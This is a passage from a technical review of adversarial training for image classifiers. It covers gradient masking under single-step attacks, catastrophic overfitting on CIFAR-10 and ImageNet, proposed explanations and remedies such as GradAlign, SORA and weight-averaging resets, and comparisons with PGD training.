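The transfer results show that Step-LL was missing harmful perturbations, but not why. Tramèr and colleagues measured the loss surface around the test images to look for the cause.

The first measurement was the approximation ratio, which divides the loss Step-LL reaches by the loss a multi-step attack reaches. On 1,000 pictures, the ratio was 19% for the undefended Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained version. For Inception ResNet v2, it was 17% without adversarial training and 8% with it.

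This ratio must be the share of the multi-step attack's loss that a single step reaches, although their description of it is ambiguous. They wrote that Step-LL "gets within 19% of the optimum loss", which would normally mean that it reaches at least 81% of it. On that reading, a fall to 7% would mean that the attack had improved, and the 0% ratio for one adversarially trained MNIST network would mean that FGSM was an optimal attack on it. But FGSM fooled that network on only 2.2% of digits, while perturbations from another network fooled it on 10.7%.

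On this reading, Step-LL was a crude approximation even on an undefended network, where it reached less than a fifth of the loss that the multi-step attack did. Its share of the maximum loss is probably smaller, since the multi-step attack may also fall short of the maximum. Step-LL could still cause errors on 69.6% of pictures because the loss can keep rising long after the network has given a wrong answer.

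If the network had become robust, the ratio would have risen towards 100%, because the maximum loss would have been low and a single step would have come close to it. The ratio instead fell to 7%, as the degenerate minimum predicts. The fall alone doesn't rule out memorization, because a network that had learned to classify Step-LL pictures correctly would also have a low loss on them, even if Step-LL still pointed in a harmful direction.

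The second measurement addresses this possibility because it doesn't depend on how the network classifies the altered pictures. It is the cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average was 0.13 for the undefended Inception v3 and 0.02 for the trained one. If both attacks moved every value by the full budget, a similarity of 0.13 would mean that they moved about 57% of the values in the same direction, and 0.02 would mean 51%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Because a picture has hundreds of thousands of values, even 57% is far from chance. Training had turned the gradient away from the direction that the multi-step attack finds.

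Adversarial training increased the average size of this network's gradient from 0.10 to 0.17, so its loss was steeper around the input pictures than the undefended network's. This contradicted the remaining explanation, suggested by Goodfellow and Papernot a few months earlier, that adversarial training mostly flattens the model and removes the gradient. A small gradient would not have protected the network anyway, since FGSM and Step-LL use only the gradient's sign and take a full-sized step regardless of its size.

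The trained network thus had steep gradients that pointed the wrong way, like the kinked model. Tramèr and colleagues also plotted the network's loss around individual pictures, along its own signed gradient and along a perpendicular direction taken from another Inception network. The loss curves sharply close to the picture, and the slope there is a poor guide to where the loss is high elsewhere in the budget.

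### Two groups of pictures

To look for large differences between pictures that averages can hide, Tramèr and colleagues took 500 correctly classified pictures. For each one, they counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations of the same size fooled the network, up to a limit of 100. A high count means that the region of harmful perturbations around a picture extends in many directions.

Tramèr and colleagues built the candidate perturbations from the network's own gradient. They started with a k × k grid of +1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular to one another and each add up to √k. To make each perturbation, they repeated one row until it covered the image, then multiplied it value by value with the gradient's signs. The k perturbations are perpendicular to one another, and each has a cosine similarity of 1/√k with the signed gradient. The team proved that no set of k perpendicular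 perturbations of this kind can all have a higher similarity. For k = 100 the similarity is 0.1, so each candidate agrees with the gradient's sign on 55% of the values.

For the undefended Inception v3, the search found more than 50 harmful directions around 30% of the pictures. For the adversarially trained network, once ε reached 10, it found no harmful directions around roughly 80% of the pictures and at least 90 directions around most of the others.

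A count of zero could mean that the picture is safe or that the gradient is misleading, because the search only tries directions related to the gradient. The transfer and multi-step results make the second explanation more likely for many of the pictures. High counts clearly show that the gradient was still a good guide for those pictures and that training had left them open to attack in almost every direction tried.

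### A random step before the gradient

On the kinked model, a random first step helped the attacker escape the misleading slope. For pictures, the randomized attack of Tramèr and colleagues first moves every value by α in a random direction, then computes the gradient at the new point x′ and spends the rest of the budget on an ordinary step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(z),\qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' - (\varepsilon-\alpha)\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta,x',y_{LL})\big)$$

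Here z is a list of random numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. This version is called R+Step-LL. The FGSM version, R+FGSM, uses the correct label and adds the second step instead of subtracting it. Tramèr and colleagues set α to half of ε. The attack takes one gradient computation, like Step-LL. They compared it with a two-step version of Iter-LL, which takes two.

| Target network | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two-step Iter-LL |
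|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error from 26.6% to 64.8%, although it left only half the budget for the gradient step. It also raised the undefended networks' error, but by at most 10.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the trained Inception v3. The increase on undefended networks suggests that loss surfaces are generally less smooth near the data.

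Two-step Iter-LL differs from the random-start attack mainly in its first step, which follows the gradient. Surprisingly, the random first step worked better against the trained Inception v3. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this network's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. The conclusion doesn't extend to the trained Inception ResNet v2, where following the gradient worked slightly better, 41.6% compared with 37.5%.

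With the randomized attack, white-box perturbations were also stronger than transferred ones, as is usual. When Tramèr and colleagues transferred R+Step-LL perturbations between the same five networks, every network was most vulnerable to its own. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 64.8% on its own perturbations and at most 34.0% on transferred ones. It had seemed more vulnerable to transferred attacks earlier only because the white-box attack computed the gradient at the original image, where the gradient was misleading.

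However, the randomized attack is a poor choice for an attacker who has to rely on transfer. When examples made on Inception v4 were tested on the adversarially trained Inception v3, R+Step-LL produced an error rate of 31.4%, compared with 36.3% for plain Step-LL. R+Step-LL could be useful to an attacker who can estimate the target's gradient at the shifted point by querying its class scores, but not to one who sees only labels.

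*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) also reports severe label leaking and gradient masking in other ImageNet networks trained on single-step attacks of size 16. Its remedy was to take two steps of size 8 toward a chosen wrong class.

### The same failure on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the experiments on MNIST with four small architectures, A to D, and FGSM training at ε = 0.3. To avoid label leaking, they computed the training perturbations from the network's predicted label instead of the correct one. Architecture B uses input dropout, which randomly drops a fifth of the input pixels during training. They also trained a version of B without it.

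| Adversarially trained network | Approximation ratio before and after training | Error on its own FGSM | Error on its own R+FGSM | Highest error on transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% → 0% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| B, with input dropout | 25% → 8% | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| B, without input dropout | 23% → 1% | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C | 25% → 0% | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| D | 49% → 16% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

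As with the ImageNet models, transferred perturbations caused more errors than the network's own FGSM perturbations in every network except B with input dropout, and a random first step made the white-box attack much stronger. Network C was the most extreme case, misclassifying 3.7% of digits perturbed using its own gradients and 29.3% of those perturbed using another network's.

In these results, a larger training budget also failed to remove the weakness, which undercuts the hopeful conclusion in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. In that paper's experiment, training at ε = 0.3 had reduced the success of transferred attacks at the same budget to 1.31%. When Tramèr and colleagues used the same training and test budget, the best transferred attack succeeded on at least 8.9% of digits for every architecture. One likely reason is that the earlier attack used a substitute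 trained on the target's answers to a limited set of queries, while the later attacks used fully trained networks with several different architectures.

D behaves a little differently from the others because it has only fully connected layers and stays close to linear. A single gradient step is a better approximation for such a network, as D's ratio of 49% before training shows, and D has less capacity to curve its loss surface. After training, D's own FGSM perturbations still caused errors on 25.5% of digits, so it had also gained less resistance to the attack it trained on.

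Architecture B gives the clearest evidence about the cause because its two versions differ only in input dropout. The version without dropout failed in the same way as the other networks. When dropout was added, the network's own FGSM perturbations were the most damaging single-step attack, and the random first step no longer helped the attack. Tramèr and colleagues suggested that randomly dropping pixels varies the perturbations used in training, which would make it harder for the network to adapt to one predictable attack.

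Input dropout was not a general remedy. Even in architecture B, the approximation ratio fell from 25% to 8%, and training converged much more slowly. It helped the other three architectures only marginally. Tramèr and colleagues did not try it on ImageNet because earlier work had found that it significantly reduces accuracy there.

Tramèr and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training on the randomized attack, R+FGSM. An MNIST network with architecture A, trained this way for 100 epochs, correctly classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% of examples made with 20 steps of PGD. In a 2020 revision of the paper, they added that later researchers had succeeded with similar training by tuning the sizes of the random step and the gradient step.

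## Catastrophic overfitting: the same failure observed during training on CIFAR-10

Training on a single-step attack with a random first step had given Tramèr and colleagues an MNIST network with only 18.0% accuracy under PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made the same idea work with two changes. They drew the starting point η from the whole budget, whereas the 2017 attack moved every pixel by exactly half of ε, and they followed it with a full-sized gradient step:

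$$\delta = \Pi\big(\eta + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y))\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$$

Here α is the step size and Π, as in PGD, brings every value back within the budget. The 2017 version averaged 34.6% accuracy under PGD over ten training runs on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs must have produced fairly robust models and others hardly robust ones. The new version averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

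Because single-step training had produced masked gradients before, Wong and colleagues also ran a check that uses no gradients. For small networks, mixed-integer programming can determine exactly whether any perturbation within the budget changes the label. At ε = 0.1, it showed that none did for 96.8% of MNIST digits on a network trained with the single-step attack, and for 96.7% on one trained with PGD. At ε = 0.3, the computation took too long. A network can therefore train on its own single-step attack without falling into the degenerate minimum.

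On CIFAR-10, the result depended heavily on the starting point and the step size. Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image classifier, with ε at 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Starting point in training | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clean picture | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
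| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The best version took 12 minutes to train on one graphics processor. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%.

The networks that ended at zero had been moderately robust earlier in training. Their accuracy under PGD then dropped to 0% within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), while they still resisted the attack they trained on. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. The network overfits to the attack, and its robustness to PGD disappears even on the training pictures. In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on its training pictures and worse on new ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the same collapse happens with FGSM and with a one-step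 version of DeepFool, an attack that estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies.

Stopping training early preserves some robustness. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single training batch after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy against the attack suddenly fell. Robust accuracy was 38.86% for the first row of the table and 40.38% for the last, but clean accuracy was only about 71% for both because training was incomplete.

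### What the random start contributes

Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by adding variety. Without it, FGSM starts from the clean picture and changes every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down, so the network never trains on smaller changes and may learn to resist only changes of that size.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation by pushing every value of each PGD perturbation to the edge of the budget, which removed the variety in their sizes. The resulting network reached 50.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. Extreme perturbations therefore don't harm training as long as their directions come from a good search.

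They proposed that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation smaller. If a value starts at random, takes a step and stays within the budget, its mean squared change is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}$$

With a budget ε of 8/255 and a step size α of 10/255, the typical change is about 7/255. With α at 16/255, it is the full 8/255, because a step of twice the budget always ends at the edge, wherever it starts. The random start failed to prevent the collapse at this larger step size. Smaller perturbations help because a single gradient step is more accurate over a shorter distance. Plain FGSM with no randomness and its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.4% with early stopping, almost the same as the 45.6% for the random start.

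Under this explanation, the random start should only postpone the problem, as it did on CIFAR-10. Plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255, and adding the random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero again. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, training collapsed after three epochs with the random start but not without it, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 pattern, though they did not repeat the runs because ImageNet training required too many resources.

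### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how far a network is from this condition by comparing the gradient at a picture with the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\text{gradient alignment}=\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

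An alignment of 1 means that the gradient keeps its direction throughout the budget, as it does for the plain model in the worked example. For the kinked model, the two gradients point the same way when the random point falls inside the kink, which covers a tenth of the budget, and in opposite directions otherwise, so its alignment is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

In a ResNet-18 trained on FGSM with ε at 8/255, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, at around epoch 23. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had been nearly as strong as PGD, which never raised the average loss more than 5% above what FGSM achieved. FGSM then became useless against this network almost at once. The measurements on the ImageNet networks of 2017 did not show such a change because they came from undefended networks and from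 networks that had finished training.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters, small enough for them to identify the part responsible. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies pixel-level noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the others. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find an equivalent filter in deep networks.

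GradAlign adds a penalty of one minus the alignment to the training loss. The attack still comes from the gradients of the network in training, but the penalty discourages the network from bending its loss surface. Making the gradient smaller does not reduce the penalty, which depends only on direction. GradAlign prevented the collapse at every budget tested, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. Training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone, because reducing the penalty requires differentiating a gradient. High alignment, like low linearization error, does not prove that a network is robust. It keeps the single-step attack informative, and the robustness has to come from training against that attack.

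*Make Some Noise* (2022) introduced N-FGSM, which adds noise to the picture and treats the noisy picture as the new training input. The noise range can exceed ε, and N-FGSM does not clip the result back to the budget, so with the same gradient step its perturbation is larger on average than FGSM's. N-FGSM still avoids the collapse in settings where the ordinary random start fails, so randomness cannot help only by making the perturbation smaller.

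### The collapse at intervals of 100 batches

These measurements compared consecutive epochs, but the collapse takes less than one epoch. Pan retrained a ResNet-18 on plain FGSM with ε = 8/255, and every 100 batches saved both the current weights and their running average, which moves 0.05% of the way toward the new weights at each update. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs.

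Between the last checkpoint before catastrophic overfitting and the next one, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the training attack no longer gave any information about PGD's direction. The model with averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout, with a cosine similarity of 0.75–0.83.

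In a finer series of checkpoints, the cosine gave some warning, declining from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD fell. The fall took about 75 batches. About 16% of the pictures that initially withstood attack became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median picture. In most of these, the correct class had only a narrow lead before the network overfitted. The pictures became vulnerable in a similar order in a second, independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

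After the collapse, the network still classified 86% of pictures correctly under a weak attack of three PGD steps of 2/255 each, but ten steps broke it. Accuracy under the three-step attack had risen during the collapse, so a researcher who monitored training with that attack would have concluded that robustness was improving.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, examined the loss surface at this stage by moving pictures different distances along the FGSM direction of a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. It also dropped sharply when they moved pictures 6/255 the opposite way, which should have lowered the loss. They call this epsilon overfitting, since the network has learned to resist perturbations of particular sizes. The kinked model also has a narrow bump close to the input and a region of failure on the side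 that the gradient points away from.

### A rewarded minimum or an unnoticed drift

Tramèr and colleagues argued that the training loss rewards the degenerate minimum, which would explain why training reaches it. Pan's measurements suggest that it gets there in a different way.

Pan took pairs of averaged weights w̄ and current weights w from around the time of the collapse and joined each pair by a straight line:

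$$w(a)=\bar{w}+a\,(w-\bar{w}),\qquad 0\le a\le 1$$

At points along the line, Pan recomputed the attack and measured the training loss and accuracy under PGD. For the six pairs saved after the collapse, moving from the average to the current weights reduced robustness by 69–77%, with most of the loss of robustness in about the last third of the line. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole line and was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concluded that random variation between batches makes the weights drift in a direction where the training loss hardly changes, so nothing pushes them back.

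In both accounts, the training loss is nearly the same for a robust network and a collapsed one. The accounts differ on whether the loss pushes the network towards collapse or favours neither outcome. Pan's evidence that it favours neither is the most direct so far, but there are three reasons to be cautious about it.

First, the 7.5% change is probably larger than it sounds. The training protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability of about 0.64 instead of 1. The lowest possible loss is then about 1.44, while guessing evenly among the ten classes gives a loss of 2.30. If Pan's figures include the smoothing, a 7.5% change is between 13% and 20% of the gap between these two losses.

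Second, Pan's argument that averaging cancels the drift assumes the drift has no consistent direction. Pan accepts that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, where the drift is biased and eventually shifts the average. Pan does not identify the source of the bias, but a small, steady gain in training loss would produce one, while random variation between batches would not.

Third, a collapsed network does benefit later. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy on FGSM images doubled across the collapse, which would normally mean a much lower loss. Pan also observes that once the attack stops working, the network is in effect training on clean images, which are far easier to classify.

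A training loss that stays nearly flat before the collapse and then drops would fit most of these observations. In the worked example, the loss fell only slightly until the attack changed direction, then dropped at once. But Pan's lines extend past the point where the attack fails, and the loss is no lower there. For this explanation to hold in Pan's setting, the loss would have to drop some hundreds of batches after the collapse. Following the training loss for a few more epochs could test this.

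### What the network learns instead

Other explanations look at which patterns the network uses. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) made controlled changes to ordinary image datasets, adding features that help identify the class but that a small perturbation can destroy. This was enough to cause the collapse. Because they changed the data and not the method, this is causal evidence that the collapse depends on the training images as well as the attack.

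Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, examined the channels in an early layer of collapsed CIFAR-10 networks. Adversarial perturbations barely affected most of these channels but changed a few enormously, and those few were the same for every picture. Switching them off restored much of the accuracy on adversarial pictures and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. However, they had computed the adversarial pictures on the intact network. A new attack on the altered network might have done better, so the test is stronger evidence that the original attack relied on these channels than that switching them off makes the network robust.

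*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, develops this into an account based on backdoors. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training pictures, and the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears but behaves normally otherwise. In this account, the FGSM perturbation acts as the trigger. It carries a faint pattern specific to each class, and the network learns to identify the class from this pattern through a separate internal pathway.

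Zhao and colleagues' best evidence is an intervention that should prevent a common pattern from forming in each class's perturbations. They kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and rewarded the network when new ones differed from it. Random-start FGSM training with ε at 16/255 normally collapsed, ending with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and zero under PGD. With the added term, it did not collapse and kept 21.0% accuracy under 50-step PGD. However, perturbations for different classes were clearly distinct in a healthy network and overlapped completely in a collapsed one, which is odd if they have become class labels. Zhao and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that the extra pathway dominates the gradient and the class pattern is only a weak component.

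The backdoor account extends the earlier findings on label leaking, in which networks inferred the label from the perturbation. It is also compatible with the degenerate minimum, since inferring the label this way can produce a low training loss without robustness. It is harder to reconcile with Pan's drift, because learning a useful trigger should lower the training loss, and Pan found no fall at the time of the collapse. When Pan restored the earlier weights in the fifth of the network that had changed most, accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The damage was spread across many layers, which makes a separable pathway less likely. The spread doesn't contradict the finding about a few channels, because small changes in many weights can feed the same channel.

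In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose that the network loses features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They calculated how much each feature contributes to each class's score on adversarial images, then added up the positive similarities between classes. This total was 25.6 at the most robust point of ordinary PGD training and 9.0 at the end. In single-step training, it fell to 2.1 after the collapse.

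Wei and colleagues treat the loss of shared features as an underlying mechanism of the collapse, but their evidence is only a correlation. They also found low totals in networks that had never had adversarial training. Non-robust networks may simply have low totals, in which case a low total would follow the collapse whatever the cause. For the same reason, this account is compatible with all the others. Wei and colleagues developed it mainly to explain a slower problem, in which PGD-trained networks gradually lose robustness on new pictures. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found signs that the two problems are separate. GradAlign prevented the sudden collapse, but long training still reduced robustness slightly.

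### Collapsed models under transfer attacks

The evidence of collapse comes almost entirely from multi-step attacks on the collapsed network itself. This proves that the single-step attack missed harmful perturbations, but it does not show whether an attacker using another network would find them. Pan did not test transfer attacks, and neither did Wong and colleagues or Andriushchenko and Flammarion in their main experiments. The few direct measurements of transfer attacks gave mixed results.

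Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, tracked a small MNIST network during FGSM training with ε at 0.3. They divided its loss on FGSM images by its loss on the clean originals. This ratio rose at first, then fell rapidly, and after about 2,000 updates it dropped below 1, which means that the attack was making images easier to classify. They also measured the network's loss on a fixed set of FGSM images computed on a separate, undefended network. That loss began to rise just as the ratio began to fall, whether or not the two networks had the same architecture. The network became more vulnerable to perturbations computed on other networks as attacks computed on its own gradients weakened. This is the 2017 pattern, observed here as it developed.

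Zhao and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite for CIFAR-10. They trained a network at 12/255 until it collapsed, then attacked it with perturbations from stably trained networks at budgets of 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. These transferred attacks did little damage. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar. One possible reason is that attacks on a collapsed network work through its few sensitive channels, and perturbations from a stably trained network may not affect those channels much. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

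The difference may come from the source networks. Vivek and Babu used an undefended network, as Tramèr and colleagues did for their strongest transfer results, while Zhao and colleagues used only adversarially trained ones. The datasets and architectures also differ. Nobody seems to have tested a CIFAR-10 network throughout the collapse against attacks from several undefended networks, though the experiment would take little compute.

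In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) provide related evidence from universal perturbations, single patterns that have to work on every picture. Under such an attack, an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 51.0% of pictures correctly, compared with 86.1% for a PGD-trained one. A universal pattern resembles a transferred perturbation in that it cannot exploit the details of one picture's loss surface. But Shafahi and colleagues computed the patterns on the target network itself, and they do not say whether the FGSM-trained network had collapsed.

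Zhao and colleagues also argued in 2024 that a collapse may be useful. Collapsed networks have high clean accuracy, and adding random noise to each picture at test time seemed to restore their robustness. One network trained at 16/255 reached 88.5% on clean pictures and 43.5% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, one of which needs no gradients. The same noise did not help a network without adversarial training. However, their description suggests that the attacker computes the perturbation before the noise is added. An attacker who knew about the noise could average the gradient over many random draws, so the defence needs to withstand that attack before anyone relies on it.

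### Remedies that keep the attack on the model

Vivek and Babu's remedy was dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. Conventional dropout in the final layers had not helped in earlier work, but they placed it after every non-linear layer, started with a high rate and gradually reduced it to zero. They report that the resulting networks resisted multi-step attacks about as well as PGD-trained ones.

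SORA, Teymourian and colleagues' method, adapts the attack to the curvature of the loss surface. It compares the gradient at the attack's starting point with the gradient at its endpoint. Training already computes the first gradient to build the attack and nearly all of the second to update the weights, so the comparison adds almost no computation. In one run, the cosine between these gradients started to drop around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

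SORA uses the same two gradients to choose the step size. Let v be the slope of the loss at the end of the step, measured along the step, divided by the slope at the start. If v is 1, the loss rose in a straight line and a long step is safe. If the slope declines steadily over a step of length α₀, the loss will peak at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}$$

The method keeps a running average of v, caps α* at a maximum, and draws the step for each pixel value at random between zero and α*. When the loss surface starts to curve, the steps get shorter, so the attack lands on the bump that a full step would jump over, and training then counteracts the bump. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented the collapse and matched or exceeded the robustness of earlier methods, using the same settings on every dataset.

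Pan's remedy is to return training to the running average of the weights, which stays robust while the current weights collapse. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out pictures. If accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with the average. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, and in the first bad epoch of every collapse it fell at least 9.6 points below.

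The resets work only with a training method whose average stays robust, so Pan built one. It adds two penalties that keep the network's outputs on clean and altered pictures close together:

$$\mathrm{CE}(z_c,y)+\frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c-Z_a\|_*+m\,\|z_c-z_a\|_2^2$$

CE is the usual classification loss, z<sub>c</sub> and z<sub>a</sub> are the outputs for a clean picture and its altered version, and Z<sub>c</sub> and Z<sub>a</sub> are the matrices of those outputs for a batch of B pictures. The middle term compares the outputs across the batch using the nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size, and the last term compares them picture by picture. γ and m set the strength of each penalty. Only the clean picture's output is compared with the label, and the penalties teach the model to give the altered picture the same answer by pushing the two outputs together.

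The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. All figures except Pan's come from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a 21-method comparison that Pan co-wrote. The benchmark uses the checkpoint with the highest accuracy against PGD on held-out images, so plain FGSM does not score zero.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
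| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| Best earlier single-step method | 50.10% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Pan's method takes about half as long as multi-step training. It performs about as well on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. No resets occurred on CIFAR-100 or in the Tiny-ImageNet runs reported in the table, so those results come from the penalties alone. On CIFAR-10, the method without resets collapsed in two of four runs, to about 7.5%. With resets available, none of the four runs collapsed, but only one needed a reset. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

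A controlled comparison gives better evidence that the reset itself works. Pan repeated the run that had needed resets, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10. The two runs were identical up to epoch 18. The run with the 8-point threshold reset in time and finished at 50.61%. The run with the 10-point threshold reset one epoch later, when the average already included some of the damage, and finished at 7.94%.

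Resetting fails whenever the averaged weights are not robust. With plain FGSM training it reached only 38.34%, hardly better than choosing the best checkpoint, because the average loses robustness along with the current weights. Without a limit on the number of resets, the program reset 68 times in 100 epochs. A version of Pan's own method that needs less computation, run with strong penalties, never became steadily robust, and all three runs ended below 8% despite the resets. In another failure, accuracy under PGD stayed at 59% on the held-out pictures while accuracy on the test pictures fell to 26%, so the program had no indication that a reset was needed.

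Pan also reports that a small change to the penalties can reward masking. The penalties above compare the altered picture with the clean one. If they instead compared it with the attack's random starting point, both pictures would come from the attack, and the network could reduce the penalty by flattening its loss only along the direction of the attack's next step. The network would remain as vulnerable as before in other directions. The flattening would weaken the attack, which would lower the penalty further and encourage more flattening. Pan writes that this feedback loop destroyed the network's robustness.

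This mechanism, another form of the learner's influence over its own attack, is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. In Pan's detailed results, the single run with the penalty anchored at the starting point reached 49.85% accuracy under AutoAttack. An existing method, FGSM-MEP, also uses this kind of penalty. When Zhao and colleagues trained a network with it at a perturbation budget of 16/255 for their 2026 paper, the network ended with 80.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.08% under AutoAttack. Random-start FGSM training without the penalty also collapsed at that budget, so the penalty failed to prevent the collapse but did not necessarily cause it.

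## Multi-step adversarial training: what a stronger attack on the same model achieves

PGD training, like single-step training, takes its perturbations from the gradients of the network being trained. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues compared the two methods on a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, with ε at 8/255. The network trained on FGSM correctly classified 95.1% of its own FGSM examples, more than the 90.3% it reached on clean pictures, but 0.0% of its PGD examples. The network trained on 7-step PGD reached 87.3% on clean pictures, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The parameters influenced the training attack in both cases, so that influence alone cannot explain why FGSM training failed against PGD.

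### Why repeated steps are harder to mislead

The loss has many local peaks within the budget, so PGD may miss the highest one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses, with no outliers far above the rest. If that is typical, a single run from a random point finds about as high a loss as any gradient attack would. They concluded that a network that withstands PGD should withstand every attack that relies on gradients. Higher, isolated peaks might still exist, but gradient methods would rarely find them.

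Repeated steps without a random start fail against the kinked model from the worked example, because its slope points the wrong way between −0.1 and 0.1. An attack that takes three steps of size 1/3 from the input itself moves to 1/3, back to 0 and to 1/3 again, and never reaches the misclassified region. If the attack starts from a random point within the budget, 45% of the starting points lie to the left of the kink, and from all of these it reaches x = −1, where the loss is 1.038. These starts alone add 0.467 to the average training loss. The flat model with a score of 1, which is robust, has a training loss of only 0.313, so it now has the lower loss, whereas under FGSM the kinked model did. A steeper kink, which reduced the FGSM loss to 0.0001, now gives a training loss of at least 3.15.

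This kind of robustness needs a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks on PGD examples, the networks gave every digit the same label. Training with 7-step PGD also takes about four times as much computation as training with FGSM.

Mądry and colleagues also tested transfer attacks. The table shows the accuracy of their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 for each network that supplied the attack's gradients.

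| Attack | The network itself | A second PGD-trained copy | An undefended copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| 7-step PGD | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |

The network's own gradients produce the most damaging perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues found the opposite for ImageNet networks trained on Step-LL. Perturbations from the undefended copy lower accuracy by less than two points. On MNIST, with ε at 0.3, the strongest white-box attack (100 PGD steps from each of 20 starting points) left 89.3% accuracy, and every transferred attack left at least 95.4%.

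### Looking for masking in PGD-trained networks

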